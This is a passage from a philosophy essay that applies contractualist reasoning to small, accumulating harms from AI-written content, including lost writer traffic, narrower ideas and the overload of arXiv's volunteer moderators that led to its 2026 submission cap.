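These studies measure web pages, models' answers and visits to one encyclopedia. None follows readers long enough to show whether they end up knowing less or having fewer ideas, and nobody can observe the web as it would have been without AI. A person who reads duller pages may also have learned more from a chatbot that answers in her own language, and these studies would not detect that gain.

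*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that people who assess AI safety tend to miss gradual harms. On social media, every post a person sees may be acceptable while the feed as a whole keeps her views narrow. Similarly, someone might repeatedly ask an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply could be kind and reasonable, yet over months the replies might make it harder for him to consider any other explanation.

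Li and colleagues call the failure to look for such harms "trajectory neglect". They think it happens because slow harms have no dramatic moment, are hard to attribute to a cause and are expensive to measure. They present their mechanisms as possibilities to investigate, and say that repeated use can also help people. For example, some studies have found that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness. Their argument is a good reason to collect better evidence, but a contractualist needs to know how somebody's life goes worse before counting a complaint.

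### Who loses, and how much

The evidence is patchy, so we can only make rough estimates. Suppose a writer earns $40,000 a year from her website, and 80 percent of her readers arrive from search engines. Losing 5 percent of those readers, as Wikipedia did, would cost her $1,600 a year, and losing 13 percent would cost her about $4,200.

Suppose that human writers choose a river for 30 percent of their metaphors for time, and AI models choose it for 80 percent of theirs. If a quarter of what an ordinary reader reads is AI-written, rivers make up 42.5 percent of the metaphors for time that she meets. About one in eight of those metaphors is a river that would have been something else if humans had written everything she read.

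| Who loses | Loss from one act | Loss from all the acts together | Where the losses land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who believes a false page | Usually a few minutes, occasionally her health | Unknown, with no measured rise in errors | On a few people |
| Writer who lives on search visits | A few cents | $1,600 to $4,200 a year | On her |
| Reader who meets fewer ideas | Nothing she could notice | One metaphor in eight, and similar losses elsewhere | On nearly everyone |

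Contractualists have no special difficulty with cases where a single page harms a reader. If someone publishes a machine-written page about drug doses without checking it, and a reader follows it and damages her liver, her complaint is far stronger than the publisher's complaint about having to check. Her complaint is just as strong even if the web as a whole is as accurate as before.

Each of the writer's losses is tiny, but they all fall on her, so she can add them up as Ana added her cents. However, losing customers is not normally enough for a complaint. In Jubb's example, shopkeepers lose customers to a supermarket, and he doesn't think the shoppers owe them compensation. The writer would be in the same position if people left her site for a better one.

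But a search company may have used the writer's own articles to produce the summary that keeps her readers away. She can object to the principle "Anyone may answer questions from a writer's work, and keep her readers, without paying her." Part of her objection is that this is unfair. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) explains that Scanlon counts unfairness as a personal reason separate from any loss of well-being.

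People who use the summaries have interests on the other side. If a summary saves someone 20 seconds on each of 1,000 searches a year, it saves her five and a half hours. That might be enough reason to reject a ban on summaries. But it is no reason to reject a rule that search companies must pay writers or let them opt out, because she would still have most of the summaries. Search companies would have to pay, but Google's agreement with Reddit suggests that Google can afford at least some deals of this kind.

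### Objecting to a condition

A reader who meets fewer ideas has a harder case to make, because no single page does her significant harm. She can object to a principle that permits all the pages, which lets her count everything she will read in her lifetime. But she is then objecting to a condition she lives in, and she may be unable to name any event that made it worse.

Contractualism allows this kind of objection. Scanlon says moral principles depend on the reasons people have "to want their lives to be affected, or not affected, in certain ways", and a person's surroundings affect her life as much as events do. Scanlon's own examples of privacy and assurance concern lasting conditions rather than single events. If strangers are free to walk into your house, you have reason to object even in a year when nobody comes in.

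The reader's loss counts even though she may never notice it, since no one can miss an idea they have never come across. Contractualists ask how people's lives go under a principle, not just what people notice about their lives. A child with ten books at home has less to think about than a child with a thousand, even if both are content.

She might also complain that she can no longer trust what she reads. Suppose she spends an extra ten seconds on each of 20 pages a day wondering whether anyone checked them. That adds up to about 20 hours a year, more than the summaries save in the example above. But Scanlon thinks people have reason to want *justified* confidence. If web pages are as accurate as they were in 2022, her new doubts may be mistaken.

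She has a partial answer. Before AI models could write fluently, a clear, well-organized page was some evidence that a person had taken care over it. It is now weaker evidence, so she may be worse at telling careful pages from careless ones, even if the proportion of each hasn't changed. Nobody has measured how much this matters.

How much her complaint can achieve depends on what she is asking for. Scanlon calls contractualist justification "interactive", because whether one person's reasons are sufficient depends on the reasons of people in other positions. If she wants a ban on publishing AI-written text, she has to consider someone like Tomasz, who writes poor English and uses a chatbot to take part in discussions he used to watch in silence. Dolezal and colleagues mention people in his position as possible beneficiaries. His complaint is plainly stronger than hers, because a ban would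 take away his voice in those discussions, while she would lose some variety without one.

She could instead ask AI companies to make their models' answers more varied by default. Jiang and colleagues think companies need to change how they train models, because otherwise users have to choose the right settings themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues found that just changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. If the answers stay as good, a company could add such an instruction itself with little burden, and hardly anyone would have a reason to object. Even a very small complaint is enough to reject a principle when nobody has a larger complaint against the alternative.

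So contractualists can take tiny losses seriously when they are easy to prevent, but have more trouble when preventing them places a moderate burden on somebody. Suppose one editor could keep a popular reference site lively by giving up every Saturday, which would give each of a billion readers one fresh idea a year. Pairwise comparison favors the editor. Scanlon's revised view might favor the readers, but only if gains this small are relevant and enough of them can outweigh the loss of her Saturdays.

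A narrower range of ideas could also do serious harm to a few people. A patient may die because their doctor never came across an unusual suggestion that would have saved them. That patient would have as strong a complaint as anyone who dies in a heatwave. But researchers can estimate deaths from heat, and no one has a comparable estimate of the harm done when ideas never reach the right person.

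### The Grand Canyon and the web

Some people will think that a rich and accurate stock of shared knowledge is valuable in itself, and that this accounting leaves out the most important thing by adding up only what each reader gets from it.

Munoz-Dardé discusses similar cases, such as a proposal to turn the British Museum into a luxury hotel or to build an industrial park on the slopes of Mount Snowdon. The natural objection is that the museum and the mountain are too valuable to treat like that. Under Scanlon's impersonalist restriction, this is not a ground for rejecting a principle, so people can object only by appealing to their own interest in the museum or the mountain.

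Scanlon doesn't deny that such things have value. In a passage Munoz-Dardé quotes, he says that many people think we have reason not to flood the Grand Canyon simply because it is valuable. He thinks it would be natural to say that flooding it is wrong, in a broad sense. But if no person has a claim that it should survive, flooding it doesn't wrong anyone.

He keeps the restriction because contractualism describes only what people owe to each other. As Parfit quotes him, reasons for rejecting a principle "correspond to particular forms of concern that we owe to other individuals", and impersonal reasons do not. The restriction also protects the people who would have to give way. Without it, somebody with nothing at stake could demand that Tomasz stop publishing, on the ground that literature would be better without him.

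Parfit thought that Scanlon was winning this argument by definition. If "wrong" just means "ruled out by principles that nobody could reject for personal reasons", then impersonal reasons are irrelevant. But the theory is then true by stipulation, and we learn nothing from it about whether we should avoid the acts it calls wrong. To make a substantial claim, Scanlon has to say that acts his test rules out are therefore wrong in other senses too, such as being blameworthy or giving people reason to feel remorse.

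Parfit argued that once Scanlon claims that, he cannot dismiss the badness of outcomes so easily, because it may also help to make acts blameworthy. If Scanlon keeps the restriction, he might have to admit that an act his test condemns is sometimes justified because it prevents something much worse. Parfit thought Scanlon had a strong reason to drop it, because his theory could then explain everything that makes acts wrong.

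Parfit (2017) makes a fairly modest proposal in *Responses*. People could appeal to how badly things would go, but only in special cases such as the selfish energy policy, where nobody who lives later is worse off than they would otherwise have been. In other cases, Scanlon could keep his claim that people must appeal to burdens on themselves or others.

This would not help the reader who meets fewer ideas in 2026. She already exists and can point to her own loss, so hers isn't one of Parfit's special cases. Her problem is that the loss is small. If she could object that the world is worse with so much variety missing, she would be indirectly counting everyone else's small losses, and the football viewers could use the same argument against Jones. Parfit accepted appeals to such totals, but to do so he also dropped the individualist restriction.

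Suppose that volunteers gradually abandon sites like Wikipedia, that companies train each new model mostly on the output of earlier ones, and that by 2150 people have a much poorer stock of ideas. Like the later victims of climate change, most of those people would not otherwise have existed, so they could not say that they had lost a richer web. Corey Katz notes that several philosophers think Scanlon's theory can get around this problem, but Kumar's attempt faces the same difficulty here as it did with emissions. Parfit's revision could help these later people, since it lets people now alive object simply because things would go much worse, though nobody has yet shown that they will.

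Apart from such cases, shared knowledge seems to need the revision less than the Grand Canyon does. Suppose a meteorite destroys a satellite carrying the only copy of a million accurate pages that nobody would ever have read. Some people may feel regret, but little seems to have gone wrong. Most of the value of knowledge depends on somebody knowing it, and the people who know it have personal reasons to want it.

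There may also be a position between Scanlon's and Parfit's. Munoz-Dardé reports that, in his article "Contractualism and Justification", Scanlon allowed impersonal reasons to help explain whether rejecting a principle is reasonable, even though they cannot be anyone's ground for rejecting it. She adds that a more modest contractualism could let the value of a museum or a mountain limit policy directly, but wonders what would then remain distinctive about it.

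The difference would matter for someone who fills a website with 100,000 accurate but pointless machine-written pages to earn $50 from advertisements. Each visitor loses a few seconds. Under strict pairwise comparison, he can reasonably reject a rule against doing this, because $50 is worth more to him than a few seconds are to anyone else. If the value of shared knowledge can also count, his rejection may be unreasonable. But even under pairwise comparison, his objection is the strongest only while hardly anyone else does the same. If a million people fill websites this way, each reader may lose hours every month looking for something worth reading, and she can then reasonably reject a principle permitting it because of her own lost time.

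## Papers sent to arXiv: an institution overloaded by acceptable acts

A website owner can publish 100,000 pages without anyone checking them first, but a volunteer has to look at each paper sent to arXiv before it is posted. arXiv is a free online archive, used most heavily in physics, mathematics and computer science, where authors post papers without waiting for peer review. The volunteers, called moderators, check that each paper belongs in its category and meets basic scholarly standards, but they don't review it in depth. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts their number at about 300.

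AI has made papers much quicker to write, and arXiv's moderators have had trouble keeping up. The September figures below come from arXiv's own statement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Cutts gives the figure for November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The last column assumes 300 moderators throughout.

| Month | Papers submitted | Papers per moderator |
|---|---|---|
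| September 2016 | 9,869 | 33 |
| November 2022 | 17,271 | 58 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 69 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 135 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | 141 |

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope" and "salami papers" (slices of a single study submitted separately). Gault also quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council. Dietterich blames a relatively small proportion of authors who send in many poor papers, and says other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

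The October figure, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), was a record. If submissions had kept growing at their average pace over the previous two years, October's total would have been about 41,500. One month is too short to test the cap, and October may be a busy month. But if arXiv enforced the cap without exceptions, at least 21,076 different people submitted papers that month, so either the load doesn't come mainly from a few people or those few quickly found others to submit for them.

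### One paper in 42,000

Suppose Hana sends arXiv one paper in October. The paper breaks no rule and may be very good, and it makes up about one 42,000th of the month's load.

Suppose also that the moderators can check 40,000 papers a month. Hana's paper takes up 1/40,000 of their monthly capacity, or about 66 seconds. If papers are already waiting, everyone behind her in the queue waits 66 seconds longer, which no one will notice. If the queue lasts for another month, 40,000 authors each lose 66 seconds, which adds up to a month of waiting. A utilitarian has to weigh that month against the value of the paper. A contractualist who tests single acts compares Hana's interest in publishing with one author's loss of 66 seconds, and Hana's interest is much stronger.

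Unlike the second bullet in the case of the two shooters, her paper makes things slightly worse for other people. An author in the queue can therefore add up the effects that the papers ahead of his have on him. If 2,152 more papers arrive in a month than the moderators can check, he waits about a day and a half longer.

In May 2026, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously AI-generated work. Dietterich explained that authors are responsible for any errors, plagiarism or false references that AI puts into their papers. Objecting to such papers doesn't require a theory of tiny contributions. Hana's paper is a harder case because the only problem with it is that so many others are submitted too.

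### A threshold or a slow decline?

Whether the moderators face a threshold depends on what they do when they fall behind. If they keep checking every paper as carefully as before, there is a fairly sharp threshold. In the simplest model of a queue, where moderators can check *C* papers a month and *A* papers arrive, the average wait is 1/(*C* − *A*) months as long as *A* is smaller than *C*. Once *A* is larger, the wait keeps growing. The following results assume a capacity of 40,000 papers a month.

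| Papers arriving each month | Wait for a new paper |
|---|---|
| 36,000 | 11 minutes |
| 39,900 | 7 hours |
| 42,152, every month for a year | 20 days, and rising |
| 42,152 at first, then growing at the recent pace for a year | Nearly 3 months, and rising |

The short waits are unrealistic because real moderators sleep and have other jobs. The jump between the second and third rows is the important part.

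Moderators could instead keep the queue short by spending less time on each paper. They would then let through more bad papers and turn away more good ones, and these errors would increase gradually. There might also be a second threshold, at which volunteers start to quit. If 30 of the 300 left, the rest would each have 11 percent more work, and some of them might leave too.

To find out which is happening, arXiv could compare waiting times with submissions, have experts recheck a sample of decisions from 2022 and 2026, and count the moderators who quit. A sudden rise in waiting times would point to a threshold, while a slow rise in mistakes would point to a decline. arXiv would have to check each category separately. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the cap, notes that submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those in other categories doubled. The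 delays Dietterich describes suggest that some queues have already passed their limit, but others may be far from it.

Academic journals, whose reviewers spend far longer on each paper, are under similar strain. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20 percent in 2025, to more than 4.2 million. The International Conference on Machine Learning received more than twice as many papers in 2026 as in 2025, according to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026). Reviewers were already becoming hard to find. Achim cites data from a large submission system on which invitations to review more than doubled, while the share accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024, so the number of reviewers stayed roughly the same. In Achim's mathematical model, making papers easier to write can worsen the shortage. Editors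 find it harder to tell strong papers from weak ones, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak ones and volunteer less because they feel they achieve less. Past a certain point in the model, the amount of research that reviewers verify stops growing and may fall, even if editors make the best possible decisions.

### Who can object

Under the principle "Anyone may send arXiv as many acceptable papers as they can produce," a moderator who spends five minutes on each paper would have given up about five hours in November 2022 and more than eleven in September 2026. He bears all those hours himself, so he can add them up when he objects to the principle. He can limit his loss by quitting, but then the other moderators have to take on his share. The freedom to quit is also a poor justification for wearing out volunteers.

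For most authors in the queue, the delay is only an annoyance. A few are harmed more, such as a researcher who needs her paper online before a job application closes, or one whose rival posts the same result first. If submissions kept growing and the delay reached three months, it would be serious for many people. Readers have to sort through more thin papers, but their complaint is weaker, for much the same reasons that apply to readers of AI-written web pages.

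Authors held back by the cap have complaints too. Avasthi mentions a lab with three papers to post after two years of work, and a student posting thesis chapters. The lab's third paper has to wait until the next month. Someone working alone who finishes four good papers a month is much worse off, because she falls two further behind every month. After a year she has 24 unposted papers, which would take another year to clear.

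Some details make the cap harder on people like her. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that a rejected paper still counts towards the month's limit of two, though one that the author withdraws before its announcement does not. The cap has no exception for conference deadlines or backlogs. And because arXiv counts only the person who submits a paper, co-authors can take turns, which a person who works alone cannot do. telescoper (2026), a blogger who writes about astronomy, expects large collaborations to take turns, and Avasthi points out that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers, can do so too.

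Still, without a cap, the solo author would also have to wait in the queue. Like someone who repeatedly gains or loses minutes, she has to consider both positions. If a cap would prevent a three-month delay to every paper, she does better under it unless she writes a great deal. If the cap doesn't shorten the queue, she is worse off under it.

The cap hardly affects Tomasz, who writes poor English and relies on a chatbot. arXiv requires an English version of every paper, and it permits authors to use AI if they disclose it. A ban on AI-written prose would also cut the number of papers, but it might shut him out completely, which would give him a stronger complaint than anyone has about waiting a few weeks.

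### A cap, a fee or a screen

Something has to limit the load, but it need not be a cap. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford 2026) compares a cap with a fee that would bring in the same number of papers. An advantage of a cap is that authors only have to rank their own papers to choose which to submit. They seem to be fairly good at this, though they overestimate their chances of acceptance. Lawford cites a study in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did, and a survey in which authors typically gave their papers a 70 percent chance of acceptance when the true rate was about 25 percent.

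Suppose each author has ten possible papers, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone sends their best two, Lawford's formula gives an average value of 0.86. A fee that everyone found equally burdensome would raise the average slightly, to 0.90, because an author with five excellent papers could send all five. But fees burden some people more than others. Suppose half the authors find the fee twice as burdensome as the other half. To keep the total number of papers the same, the fee has to be so high that the better-off authors send four papers each and the others send none. The average value then falls to 0.80.

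The strongest complaint against a plain fee therefore comes from someone who can no longer afford to post anything. Being unable to post is worse than waiting a month, so pairwise comparison favors the cap, as does the total in this example.

A quality screen has the opposite problem, because it could help nearly everyone while treating a few people badly. The social science archive SocArXiv already has a minimal screen. Its *Moderation Policy* requires papers to at least claim to make an original contribution or offer an informative review of earlier work, but human moderators apply this test, so it doesn't save them much reading. Avasthi would rather have machines check whether the statistics match the data, and let papers through quickly if their authors attach the data, code and records behind them.

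Suppose 30,000 of a month's papers are good, and a machine screen wrongly rejects 1 percent of them but shortens the wait for the rest by five days. Then 300 authors lose their place in the archive, and 29,700 authors save a total of 148,500 days. If we add up the complaints, the screen is worth having unless each wrongful rejection is as bad as 495 days of waiting. If we compare only the strongest complaints, the screen is worse than the cap, because losing a place is worse for an author than waiting five more days or holding a third paper back for a month.

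So the two methods give different verdicts on this screen, but a right of appeal could bring them into agreement. If moderators corrected every wrongful rejection within three weeks, the strongest complaint against the screen would be a three-week delay, which is less than many authors face under the cap. The screen would still have the better total. Even if a third of the 12,000 bad papers also led to appeals, the moderators would have about 4,300 papers to read instead of 42,000, though some bad papers would get past the machine.

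arXiv would first have to build such a screen. Sigurðsson of arXiv told CERN Courier that there is no lack of possible tools. The hard part is testing them and putting them into use, especially since they soon become outdated as AI improves and authors react. Until a screen works, arXiv's choice is between the cap and other fairly simple rules.

A fee could also be gentler than a cap. arXiv could let everyone post two papers a month free and charge for any more to fund checking them. At five minutes per paper and $60 an hour, checking each one would cost about $5. A prolific author could pay instead of waiting, and if the fee covered the extra work, nobody would wait longer than under the cap. People without money could object that richer rivals get their results out first. This is a real complaint about fairness, and it fits the mission of sharing research "quickly and freely", which Inside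 Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes. But it seems weaker than the complaint of someone with 24 papers she cannot post.

Authors could also share the work. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that each paper sent to a conference should name one of its authors to read other papers, after an optional AI check has turned back papers that aren't ready. The number of readers would then grow with the number of papers, but authors would get no written review if their paper was cut before the final stage. If arXiv adopted something similar, an honest author might spend only a few minutes per paper, but people who send in junk would become checkers too.

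### The day before the rule

On September 30, someone who had already sent arXiv two papers that month could send a third. A month later, she would have had to evade the cap to do so, for example by using a friend's account. Her third paper would have delayed everyone behind her by 66 seconds on either day. Could sending it be wrong on the second day but not on the first?

A contractualist can say that it could, because other people are now holding back and she would be taking advantage of their restraint. Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices supports this if the cap is fair and people widely accept it. Hardly anyone had time to accept the cap before it took effect. But arXiv runs the archive and can set terms for using it, so authors were already under the kind of authority that Kahn thinks the people at the lake should create.

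The cap is less clearly fair. Avasthi complains that arXiv blames a small share of authors and then restricts everybody, including people in categories that have grown much less. If a narrower rule would protect the moderators just as well, a careful author could reasonably reject this one. But under arXiv's earlier, narrower rule, moderators restricted unusually heavy submitters at their own discretion, which took up their time and required them to judge how many papers one person could plausibly write. A fixed limit of two is cruder and somewhat arbitrary, as any number would be, but it takes no judgment.

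This justifies the cap better as a temporary measure than as a permanent one. A month's delay is a small burden if it gives arXiv time to build something better, but the solo author's backlog grows for as long as the cap lasts. Her complaint gets stronger the longer arXiv keeps the cap without building a replacement, particularly if submissions keep rising anyway. Avasthi says arXiv has set no criteria for lifting the cap.

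The October 1 cap changed much less for someone who used AI to produce twenty thin papers a month. arXiv's standards already excluded many such papers, and moderators could already limit how many he sent. When arXiv restricted review articles in computer science in 2025, The Decoder noted that this was not technically a new rule either, since moderators had only ever accepted such articles at their discretion. The cap made bad behavior easier to stop, but the people whose permissible acts it made wrong are mostly careful authors with three good papers.

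*Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) doubts that caps have much effect even on careless authors. It predicts that if conferences strictly limited the number of papers per author, prolific researchers would take their names off minor papers rather than hold those papers back. At arXiv, they could keep their names on as long as a co-author submitted the paper.

### What AI users and AI companies owed before October

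Authors could have known about the overload well before the cap, because arXiv had already restricted review articles and, in January 2026, had begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. A moderator could therefore reject the principle "Anyone may send whatever AI helps them finish until arXiv forbids it." He loses hours every month under that principle, while a more considerate one would burden authors fairly little. They would have to check what the AI wrote, disclose that they used it, and send one complete paper instead of splitting it into four. Someone who posts often might also volunteer as a moderator.

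They did not have to hold back good papers. If Hana had kept a third paper to herself in September, she would have lost a publication and saved each person in the queue about a minute. She could reasonably reject a duty to do that alone, though not a duty to support a fair limit for everyone.

AI companies are in a different position because each affects a great many papers at once. 闻乐 recalls that the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool called Prism to write up an experiment he had never done in 54 seconds. A company that sells such a tool can fairly answer someone who blames it for one bad paper by saying that its users decide what to submit, but the company still decides how easy to make paper-writing for all of them.

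Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that many institutions have never needed formal limits because sending them hundreds of documents used to take so much work. AI removes that obstacle, so an institution can be overloaded even when every request is acceptable. Großmann thinks that developers and institutions should work together directly when AI agents begin to overwhelm a public submission system, and that those who deploy the agents should remain accountable. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends acting earlier, by checking in safety reviews whether an AI system weakens an institution's ability to correct errors.

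A moderator could reasonably reject a principle that let companies do none of this. The companies could easily have warned arXiv before releasing such tools, or helped authors attach a record of how they produced a paper. They could also have helped to pay for moderation. At $5 a paper, checking everything arXiv receives at October's rate would cost about $2.5 million a year, which is not much for several large companies to share. They did not owe it to the moderators to refuse to help people write papers, because refusing would have left Tomasz without the help he needs.
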